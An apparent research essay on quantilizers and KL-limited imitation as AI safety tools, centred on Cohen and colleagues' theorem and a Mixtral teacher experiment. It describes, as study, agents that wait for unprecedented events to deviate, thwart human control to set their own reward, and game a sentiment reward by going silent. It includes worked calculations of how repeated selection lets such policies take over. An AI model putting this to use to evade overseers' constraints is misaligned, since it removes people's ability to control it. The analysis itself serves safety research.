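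Models also estimate authors' skill internally, at least in chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used a model's internal activations to predict the ratings of the players in a game. Shifting those activations towards high skill multiplied the model's win rate by up to 2.6 on randomly set-up boards, but helped only slightly from the standard starting position. The random boards probably resembled games between weak players, so the model had been playing below its ability on them.

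### Why the predicted author may be an AI

A text model may predict what an AI author would write, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a major obstacle to using such models safely. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. They expected the same change in other kinds of work. They saw an early sign of the problem in a version of GPT-3.5, which ended an article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer". That model had already had some assistant training, which may have influenced the answer.

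Their main worry is that the predicted AI could be malicious. Suppose someone asks for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to find one that quickly, so the most probable source of such a document may be an AI trying to manipulate its readers. The predictor needs no examples of such an AI in its training text, as long as it can infer that one might exist. It also doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since even a human researcher who did their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write would be a dangerous person to take advice from.

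Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without a remedy, the method is safe only if dangerous AI was unlikely to appear anyway. One remedy they consider is using the prompt to describe a world with less AI, for example through news reports that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a prompt can only supply observations, and a sufficiently powerful AI could have faked them. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 that such an AI already exists and is faking whatever the prompt describes. If the prompt describes something that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance, the odds are 100 to 1 that the AI faked it. Adding more unlikely details to the prompt raises those odds further.

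Breaking a research problem into parts and predicting a short period of work on each could keep every prompt fairly plausible. However, the results can't safely go into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is a sign of a powerful AI. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent chance p of predicting a malicious author, one should appear about every 1/p runs.

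Other remedies change the training text. Training only on old documents makes AI authors less likely, but the model lacks recent knowledge. Removing AI-written text keeps recent human work, but if any gets past the filter, the model can still learn that some authors are AI systems. A powerful AI could also persuade people to write text that serves its goals. As a fallback, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt that describes a world in which developers build AI by a safe method, but writing that prompt requires some idea of what the method is.

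Hubinger and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that developers write a series of increasingly demanding prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when quality stops improving. A more demanding prompt after that point makes the model more likely to predict text by an AI author, without improving the work. They hope that careful prompting can safely produce the best work that any conceivable group of people could do, but they don't expect it to work beyond that.

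A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed a way around this limit: always ask for the research of a pretty good biologist, but keep training the model on its own outputs, so that the research it predicts for such a biologist gradually improves. The post's author preferred this to asking for superhuman work directly, but thought a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous AI. The method also adds AI-written text to the training data, which makes the model assign a higher probability to AI authors.

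### How much text machines now write

Much of this was hypothetical in early 2023. By late 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, so a very strong proof is often the work of an AI. AI systems also write a large share of ordinary text.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that an AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com sites, but only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. It had flagged about 1% of .com pages even in 2021, so some of the small shares may be false alarms.

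The share is higher among new articles alone. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the firm Graphite of 55,400 articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and have stayed around half since early 2025. Axios adds that many articles now mix human and AI writing, which makes them hard to count.

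These shares matter because they set the predictor's starting probabilities. If there were one AI-written paper for every two by mathematicians, the AI share of valid proofs of the strong new theorem would rise from 34% to 96%. Most machine-written web pages are nothing like mathematics papers, so the real starting share for a given prompt could be much lower or higher than the web average.

An AI author need not be malicious. Ordinary AI assistants write most of this text, and they resemble people in some ways because they learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues note that Claude, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". But the safety record of careful people is not evidence that an AI author's plan is safe, however human the plan sounds. A developer who wants to rely on such plans needs a safety record for the AI systems that wrote them.

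### Skill that needs no AI author

High skill can also come from human text alone. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did so when they sampled at a low temperature, which makes probable outputs even more probable. If players make different mistakes, the most common move is often better than any one player's choice.

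In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this skill, which they call denoising, on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable output. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

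Abreu and colleagues describe two other routes. A model can draw on whichever experts know a topic, if they write about it more than others do. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Neither route requires the model to predict what an AI author would write.

A quantilizer normally samples at temperature 1, so it doesn't automatically get the benefit of denoising. But if correct answers make up 20% of the base and the score ranks them above the incorrect ones, q = 0.2 is enough to return only correct answers. How often the base produces good work limits how much a quantilizer can gain this way.

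Yue, Chen and colleagues measured this for mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes answers that pass an automatic check more probable. A problem counts as solved within k samples if at least one of the k answers is correct. For the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, the results on held-out competition problems were:

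| Model | Solved with one sample | Solved within 256 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much better at its first attempt, but somewhat reduced the range of problems it could solve when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the pretrained models. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions, where the trained models' lead consistently shrank as the number of samples approached 256.

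Some correct answers in such tests may be lucky guesses, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns for tasks with few possible answers. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The same overall pattern appeared in programming tasks, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

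Yue and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens. Their results therefore describe a narrowed version of the pretrained model. A quantilizer with the same settings would use that version as its base, which could cause more or less harm than the full model.

### When training adds skill that the base lacks

Later experiments showed that reinforcement learning can, on some tasks, do more than make a model's existing answers more common. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace strings of letters with shorter ones. The hardest problems took too many single steps to fit in the permitted output. The pretrained model solved none of these in 1,024 samples each, but after reinforcement learning it solved many within 16. It had learned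 to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. They found a similar effect when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics usually reduced the share of problems that a model could solve within 1,024 samples. But on BoxNet, a planning task on which Qwen3-14B seldom succeeded, reinforcement learning raised that share from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from 16 pretrained samples for the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the pretrained model uses 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 about 44% of the time.

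In agent tasks that involve tools, the trained model's advantage over its base can even grow with more samples. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on one group of tasks, the trained model was slightly worse than its base with one attempt but four percentage points better with 64. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile the conflicting results, which is that reinforcement learning adds new ability if pretraining covered the task only thinly and the training problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably.

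Quantilization is useful for skills the pretrained model shows rarely, but not for skills it effectively lacks. If the model gives a correct solution 1% of the time, q = 0.01 is enough for a quantilizer with a perfect checker. If the chance is one in a billion, q has to be that small too. The quantilizer then needs about a billion samples, and Taylor's bound is too weak to be useful. A model that learned the solution by reinforcement learning can give it on the first try, but it no longer has a useful guarantee relative to its pretrained base.

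### Checkable answers and uncheckable plans

If software checks every step of a proof, the proof's author hardly matters. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that such checks can be relied on, because people don't know how to formally verify almost any of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. The checker may also have flaws, and the text of a proof might influence the people who read it. Developers can reduce the last risk by running the checker in isolation and reporting only whether it accepted the proof. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

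Checking only the final answer is weaker. In the letter puzzle, Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which resembles training on a quantilizer's selections. The automatic check covered the format and the final symbol, so successful attempts could contain invalid steps, and the model learned those too. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still leak private data in a situation the tests don't cover.

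A more skilled author may make things worse for a plan like the clinic's, which nobody can test without carrying it out. Such an author can foresee more side effects, but can also write a harmful plan that no reviewer can fault. It then matters a great deal who wrote the plan and why.

Suppose novelists, frauds and AI systems together write a share s of the base's answers to a prompt. By Taylor's bound, they write at most s/q of the answers a quantilizer keeps. In the mathematics example, s is 3%. If the quantilizer keeps only papers that score as high as the top fifth of mathematicians' papers, the other authors' papers make up at most 13% of the selection, even if all of them pass. If it keeps only papers that score as high as the top thousandth, the other authors' papers could make up 97%.

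The human-based argument therefore covers selection only up to a level that careful people reach much more often than other authors appear in the base. The growth of machine-written text lowers that level. If s were 10%, the AI share of web pages in July 2026, selecting at the one-in-five standard could give a set of papers in which 36% came from other authors. A prompt that imitates a page on a university website might lower s. It would then be reasonable to ask for a clinic plan as good as the best fifth of those careful administrators write, but not for one that abolishes waiting lists, which no administrator has managed.

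## An ideal Bayesian imitator in an unprecedented situation

Many of the problems so far come from imperfect learning, and better networks with more data would reduce them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study the problems that remain when the learner is ideal. Their imitator considers every hypothesis about the demonstrators that a computer program can express, and it updates its beliefs perfectly. They prove that an agent can stay fairly close to this imitator and still pursue its proxy utility almost without restraint once something unprecedented happens, even if no demonstrator would behave that way.

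In this setting, a single long history alternates between actions and observations. Trusted people take the first k actions, and then the agent takes over. Designers who are worried about particular outcomes only have to trust these people to avoid those outcomes.

### The Bayesian mixture and short programs

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible next action after every possible history. Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. After a history h, the weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to h. The imitator's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions:

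ξ(action | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(action | h)

Cohen and colleagues take their hypotheses and weights from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Every program that outputs predictions is a hypothesis, and a program ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) describes this prior as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus's principle, which keeps every possible explanation.

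For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses about a trader, with programs of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one starts with four times the weight, but it assigns a probability of only 20% to each of the trader's next two actions, while the longer one assigns 80%. After those two actions, the longer hypothesis has 80% of the weight. If the hypotheses assign the same probabilities to a third action, the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

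This imitator learns to predict the demonstrators very well. If one of its hypotheses, μ, describes them exactly, the average includes μ with weight w(μ), so the imitator gives any record of their behaviour at least w(μ) times the record's true probability. Its total expected loss therefore exceeds that of a perfect predictor by at most −ln w(μ), however long the record is. If μ takes 1,000 bits to write down, the limit is 693 nats, or less than 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

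### Close to the imitator and infinitely far from people

The learning guarantee limits the KL divergence of the people from the imitator. Safety requires a limit on the agent's divergence from the people, which the guarantee doesn't provide. If two towns are each within 10 km of a third, they are within 20 km of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, called the triangle inequality. Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues states that, for any ε above zero, the people and the agent can both be within ε of the imitator while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

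An imitator that, like the earlier model, gives 1% probability to an action people never take is enough to prove this. The people's divergence from that imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Even an agent that takes the action 10% of the time has a divergence of only 0.14 nats from the imitator.

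In a situation that comes up often, an ideal imitator would soon learn that people never take the action, and the 1% would shrink towards zero. Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, is about situations that have never come up.

### Why the data cannot rule out a twin

In the theorem, an event is any set of histories that a program can recognize. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

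Suppose an agent starts from an imitator of human traders, and its proxy utility is the account balance on its screen. In all the records, the exchange closes on Sundays. Every hypothesis about how the traders behave has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until the exchange first opens on a Sunday, and predicts that from then on they will do whatever makes the displayed balance highest. The twin is a valid program, so the imitator includes it among its hypotheses.

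The twin adds some number of bits, D, to the original program. These bits describe the event, the proxy utility, and a number that determines when a plan is good enough to stop searching. They also include a constant amount of code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The twin's prior weight is at least 2^−D times the original's.

Data can change this ratio only when the two hypotheses make different predictions, and their predictions are identical until the event. So when the exchange first opens on a Sunday, the twin still has at least 2^−D times the weight of the original, however many trades the imitator has seen. In the earlier calculation, 200 recorded actions cancelled a 200-bit advantage because the unlimited planner predicted those actions badly, whereas the twin predicts every recorded action exactly as well as the original does.

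Every hypothesis has a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^−D of the total weight. After the event they all follow the same policy, π*, which pursues the proxy utility. For any sequence of later actions,

ξ(actions | history) ≥ 2^−D · π*(actions | history)

Dividing, taking logarithms and averaging over the actions of π* gives

KL(π* ‖ ξ) ≤ D · ln 2

Theorem 1 states that, for any target below the highest achievable proxy utility, some policy exceeds the target while keeping its KL divergence within a limit that the paper prints as D divided by ln 2. This limit is correct but about twice as large as necessary. For D = 30, the printed limit is 43 nats, while the proof gives 21.

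The imitator extrapolates normal behaviour, giving nearly all its weight to hypotheses that predict the traders will trade on Sunday much as they do on Monday. But it cannot rule out the twins. The demonstrators' good conduct up to that point is no evidence against the twins, because they predicted all of it.

### A price that the agent pays once

The divergence in the theorem covers the agent's whole remaining life. Cohen and colleagues explain it as the amount of evidence an observer watching the actions would expect to get that the agent, rather than the base, chose them. Once the agent has taken a few actions that only the twins predicted, the imitator's posterior strongly favours the twins. The imitator then predicts the rest of the plan, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence. A plan of a million steps can therefore have the same divergence of 21 nats as a plan of ten.

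The agent can also wait before deviating from the imitator. KL divergence adds up over time, so an agent that copies the imitator for years still has its whole KL budget when something unprecedented happens. Cohen and colleagues point out that waiting is a good strategy whenever the task isn't urgent. An agent might even be able to cause an unprecedented event, for example by being the first to send a certain kind of email.

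The theorem directly concerns only high proxy utility. Cohen and colleagues connect it to harm by assuming that near-maximal proxy utility is dangerous. In their example, an agent receives rewards in the real world, and the only way to get nearly maximal reward permanently is to thwart human control and set its own reward. If the agent is clever enough to see this, it can do so within a KL budget of D · ln 2. If the proxy is harmless even at its maximum, as with a tamper-proof score for correct proofs, the theorem still holds but there is much less to worry about.

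Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance is worse, because an agent with a limit of 1% can move 1% of its probability to the actions that score highest, even if its base is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. A KL limit relative to the demonstrators themselves would at least rule out actions the demonstrators would never take.

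### Why more training data barely helps

As the record grows, fewer events are unprecedented. If the data include a Sunday opening when the traders behaved normally, the twin that waits for Sundays loses its weight. An agent then has to wait for an event that takes more bits to describe, so D rises and a larger KL budget becomes safe.

However, the safe budget rises extremely slowly. According to Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm.

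The proof uses the event "the history has reached step T", which happens exactly once and takes about as many bits to describe as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, and at every step there is another such number still to come.

An agent with a limited life can't wait for most of those, but it may not have to. A history always reaches a power of two before it doubles in length, and a program can specify a power of two by its exponent. The next power of two after a million steps is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. Writing 20 in binary takes five digits and writing 40 takes six, so by this rough count, a million times more data adds one bit to D, which raises the safe budget by 0.7 nats.

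If the record combines the working lives of many people, even one doubling may take longer than the agent will exist. The agent would then need to observe a new event, such as the Sunday opening. Such events also seem to be common. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also suggest comparing the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest one in your second month. The recent event would take longer to describe, but probably not much longer considering how much more you had seen by then.

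The number that determines when the planner stops may also take more bits to specify as the data grows, because a program has to encode roughly how improbable the observations so far were. If the observations contain a trillion bits of information, this can take about 40 bits, and doubling the data adds about one more. Cohen and colleagues expect simple patterns in the data to shorten the number, and the target can be set to any value that makes the number simple, with some loss of proxy utility. Their statement that more data only makes the events more complex is therefore slightly too strong, but the additional growth is also slow.

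### What the theorem implies for quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues state their result for KL limits and don't apply it to quantilizers. The translation below is an inference from their proof.

The proof shows that π* gives every sequence of actions at most 2^D times the imitator's probability. A quantilizer with q = 2^−D guarantees the same cap. Taylor proved that no agent under such a cap gets more proxy utility than the quantilizer. A quantilizer with this q that selects among complete courses of action therefore does at least as well on the proxy as the twins' policy.

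If D is 30 bits, the twins' share is about one in a billion, and nobody would deliberately choose a q that small. In a single decision, the probability that a 0.01-quantilizer takes an action that only the twins predict is at most about one in ten million. One mild selection from an ideal imitator is therefore fairly safe from the twins.

Repeated selection is much more dangerous. One choice at q = 0.01 spends at most 4.6 nats, but five such choices in a row allow 23 nats, and the twins' policy costs only 21. Suppose that each of the five highest-scoring actions is one that the twins would certainly take and that the other hypotheses give a probability of 1%. The quantilizer takes all five, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of the twins by 100:

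| Choices made since the event | Twins' share of the imitator's weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | One in a billion |
| 1 | One in 11 million |
| 2 | One in 107,000 |
| 3 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 90% |

None of these five actions has to be harmful or even very strange, since traders might take each of them one time in a hundred. But after the fifth, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 90% to the twins' next action, so switching off the selection would no longer help. Milder selection only delays this outcome. With q = 0.5, each choice can double the odds, so about 30 choices have the same effect.

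This is a worst case, because it requires the twins' action to score best every time. That is more likely than it may seem, since the twins and the quantilizer both favour actions that raise the same proxy.

The value of 30 bits is also optimistic for the agent. It is less than four characters of ordinary text, and a planner would probably take far more. The required number of choices grows only in proportion to D, however:

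| D in bits | Twins' share | Cost in nats | Choices at q = 0.01 that allow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One in a thousand | 6.9 | 2 |
| 30 | One in a billion | 21 | 5 |
| 100 | About 10⁻³⁰ | 69 | 16 |
| 1,000 | About 10⁻³⁰¹ | 693 | 151 |

An agent that makes one decision a minute reaches 151 in about two and a half hours. Designers who use quantilization for long tasks therefore need to limit the total selection, for example with a KL budget for the whole task or a single selection among complete plans. The twin also doesn't always need a planner. If a very simple behaviour, such as always giving the same answer, happens to score well, a twin that switches to it needs only a few bits beyond those that describe the event.

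The table of five choices assumes that the imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence about the demonstrators. Ortega and colleagues identified this treatment as the cause of self-delusion, and their remedy would help here too. If the imitator ignored the agent's own actions when updating its weights, the twins' share would stay at one in a billion. Every step that only the twins predict would then add the full 21 nats of improbability, and a long plan would be too improbable to be feasible.

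That remedy doesn't stop an agent with a budget of 21 nats from causing a disaster that takes a single action. It also makes the imitator less like a person. If the imitator doesn't know whether a driver passes obstacles on the left or the right, it would in effect choose a side again at every moment, even when halfway round an obstacle.

### Whether a real learner keeps the twins

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Cohen and colleagues show that a program can approximate the imitator's predictions better and better with more time, and they prove their result for the limit of unlimited computation. They say the main limitation of their negative results is that the algorithm is unrealistic. But they think it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry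 about real systems as they become more careful. They conclude that designers should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation if the imitator will be the base for a goal-directed agent.

A limit on computation probably weakens the twins. The prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time, so a twin can contain a short program that searches through an astronomical number of plans. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't carry out that search, though it could easily predict a switch to repeating one phrase.

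Some evidence suggests that language models share the preference for simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that OpenAI's early GPT-2 models, even when randomly initialized and untrained, give exponentially higher probabilities to sequences with short descriptions. But a preference for simple sequences, such as repetitive ones, is a much weaker property than a correct weighting of all programs. Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends the claim, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it in its title.

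*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives the most relevant theoretical result. It covers only transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. In these transformers, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function with a description length of K bits is asymptotically proportional to K/log₂ K. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. The best possible solution under weight decay in these transformers is therefore approximately the hypothesis that Solomonoff's prior would rank first.

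Musat adds that this connection holds only for the best solution. The usual ways of weighting all the networks that fit the data appear unlikely to match Solomonoff's weighting. This matters because the theorem requires a learner that keeps every twin. A twin is always longer than its original, so a learner that keeps only the best hypothesis drops all the twins.

Yet a single hypothesis can spread its probability over several continuations. Documents sometimes change direction without warning, and a predictor that gave such changes no probability would incur a huge loss whenever one occurred. A network trained on these documents learns to reserve some probability for surprises, including simple ones. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the language model Mixtral suggests that an agent can exploit this.

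Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training, may also remove twins that Bayes' rule would keep. Cohen and Hutter discuss a close relative of the twin, a network containing an agent that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. During training, the agent is useful only for approving the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that always approved would work equally well, so they expect updates to repurpose the agent's parameters. They don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. By the same reasoning, code for what to do after an event that never occurs in training doesn't reduce the loss, so training is unlikely to build or preserve it.

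### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Experiments suggest that neural networks often predict something close to an average when inputs are unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces or sketches instead of photographs. The predictions tended to move towards the best single prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data.

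They also found a likely reason. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the parts of the network that don't depend on the input had more influence on the output. Those parts alone gave roughly the average answer.

If an imitator did the same, it would respond to the first Sunday opening with the overall mix of actions in its records. It would give almost no probability to actions that people never take, so the twins would have no role and a quantilizer would select among ordinary trades. This would be much better than the theorem's worst case, but it isn't the same as being careful, because a careful driver stops at an unfamiliar flood even though the most common action in driving records is to keep going.

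The fallback can be cautious if the training target is right. In one of their experiments, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 points, and abstaining scored 0. A network trained to predict these scores falls back on their averages, which were −3.5 for each of the ten labels and 0 for abstaining. It therefore abstained more often as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right label, never abstained. An imitator is more like the classifier, unless its demonstrators often stopped to ask for help.

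The pattern did not hold for images that the researchers had deliberately altered to fool a network, where predictions moved away from the average. It also failed for a network that estimated people's ages, which gave higher ages as a certain kind of speckled noise increased, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. The altered images are the more worrying exception here, because a quantilizer also searches for unusual cases. The researchers left imitation learning and multi-step tasks to future work.

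For fine-tuned language models, the fallback depends on the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions, some of which required knowledge that the pretrained model lacked. On unfamiliar test questions, the model tended to give the kind of answer that had accompanied those unfamiliar training questions. When half of those training answers were B and half were C, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When they were all "I don't know", it increasingly gave that answer. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions did not produce this effect.

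Developers could therefore influence what an imitator does in new situations by recording how careful people act when they don't know what to do. But the same study found a related problem in reward models, the networks that often supply the proxy utility. If every unfamiliar example in its training data was correct, a reward model tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct. A quantilizer that used this score would favour the actions least covered by its base's training data.

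More recent work shows that models do not always return to average behaviour when they extrapolate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how fine-tuning a language model in one domain changes its behaviour in others, as when narrow bad training makes a model broadly unsafe. After a standard statistical transformation, the rate of a behaviour outside the training domain rose roughly linearly with the rate inside it. This relationship was much the same for the Qwen and Llama families and for different model sizes. Training only the later layers reduced the slope for unsafe behaviour, so less of that behaviour spread. So a model fine-tuned on careful people might carry some of their carefulness into new domains, along with any bad habits.

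A simple rule can also be wrong. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that see their entire earlier reasoning with models that solve each subtask in isolation. A model that sees the full text can fit the training data by relying on words outside the current subtask, but this shortcut fails once those words change. The model could have represented the correct rule, but its bias towards simplicity led it to learn the shortcut. In one respect such a shortcut is worse than a twin, because it can be simpler than the truth and have most of the weight, whereas a twin is more complex than the truth and starts with a tiny share. The error would then appear in ordinary samples as soon as the situation changed, even without any selection.

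These studies provide little evidence for planner-like twins in present networks. They do support the more general premise that a network's behaviour on familiar inputs, even when good, does not determine its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and that the training method shapes the outcome in ways designers may not expect.

### How this fits with the safety of plain imitation

Cohen helped develop both this theorem and the argument that imitation without optimization probably won't cause extinction, and the two are consistent. The twin is the kind of model that Cohen and Hutter called cumbersome in their reply to Krueger, and the D extra bits measure how cumbersome it is. With D at 30, an imitator that samples from its own predictions has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of ever reaching a point where those twins hold half the weight. The 0.01-quantilizer in the example passed that point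 after five choices.

The same applies to a stranger hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016. A predictor that considers all programs might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that non-human beings are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed mistakes to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis has to describe the beings and their scheme as well as the kind of world they are copying, so a simpler one that describes only the world should get much more weight. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a plain imitator can practically ignore the beings.

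An optimizer might not be able to neglect this risk. If the beings' scheme adds 100 bits of complexity, plain sampling follows it about once in 10³⁰ tries, but an optimizer with a KL budget of 69 nats can follow it every time. Each extra bit halves the sampler's risk but adds only 0.7 nats to the budget that an optimizer needs.

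## A Mixtral model rewarded for a student's good mood

The theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained text model from Mistral. The agent learned to say nothing while staying within that limit.

### The set-up

Each episode is a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent writes the teacher's lines and unmodified Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, scores the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent receives the score as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens, counting both speakers, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. A student's good mood is a plausible proxy for good teaching as long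 as the teacher talks roughly as teachers do.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed KL penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it, the agent never started to improve. They therefore built the limit into the network.

The agent is a single trained layer that reads Mixtral's internal activations. For each token, it outputs adjustments to the scores Mixtral gives the 32,000 possible tokens, and a number that sets how much of the remaining KL budget to use. The program then mixes the adjusted distribution with Mixtral's own in the proportion that uses that amount. After each token, the program subtracts from the budget the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that token to Mixtral's, and once the budget is used up, the agent can only copy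 Mixtral's distribution.

They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per conversation and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore show what happens when optimization succeeds, but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Paying once for silence

The agent uses enough of its 20-nat budget early on to switch to empty lines. The student then sends empty replies too, which DistilBERT gives a neutral score of 0.5.

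A cheerful reply would score higher than an empty one, but the agent earns a reward for every reply, and empty ones use very few tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary exchange takes 32 tokens and an empty one takes 8. A 256-token conversation has room for 8 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 8 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The 20-nat agent also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

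The 10-nat budget was too small for the agents to make the change in spacing or ensure that every reply was empty. They still used almost all of it to switch to silence, with moderate success.

Silence is expensive to start but cheap to continue. To see why, imagine a base that expects one teacher in 10,000 never to speak, and expects all other teachers to leave 1% of their lines empty. An agent that is always silent pays the following:

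| Teacher's line | Base's probability that it is empty | Cost in nats | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.7 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

As with the twins in the theorem, the total KL divergence is bounded, here by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, even over thousands of lines. The real agents showed a similar pattern, with the first few empty replies contributing a large share of the KL divergence from all such replies.

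### Worse teaching, and more of it in longer chats

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The percentages below are how often it preferred the agent named first:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
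| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are two to five percentage points, which implies roughly 300 pairs per comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a weak judge is enough to detect that a teacher has stopped speaking.

They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though a lower divergence per token might be expected to keep the agents closer to plain Mixtral. The switch adds to the divergence only once, and a longer conversation has more text after it.

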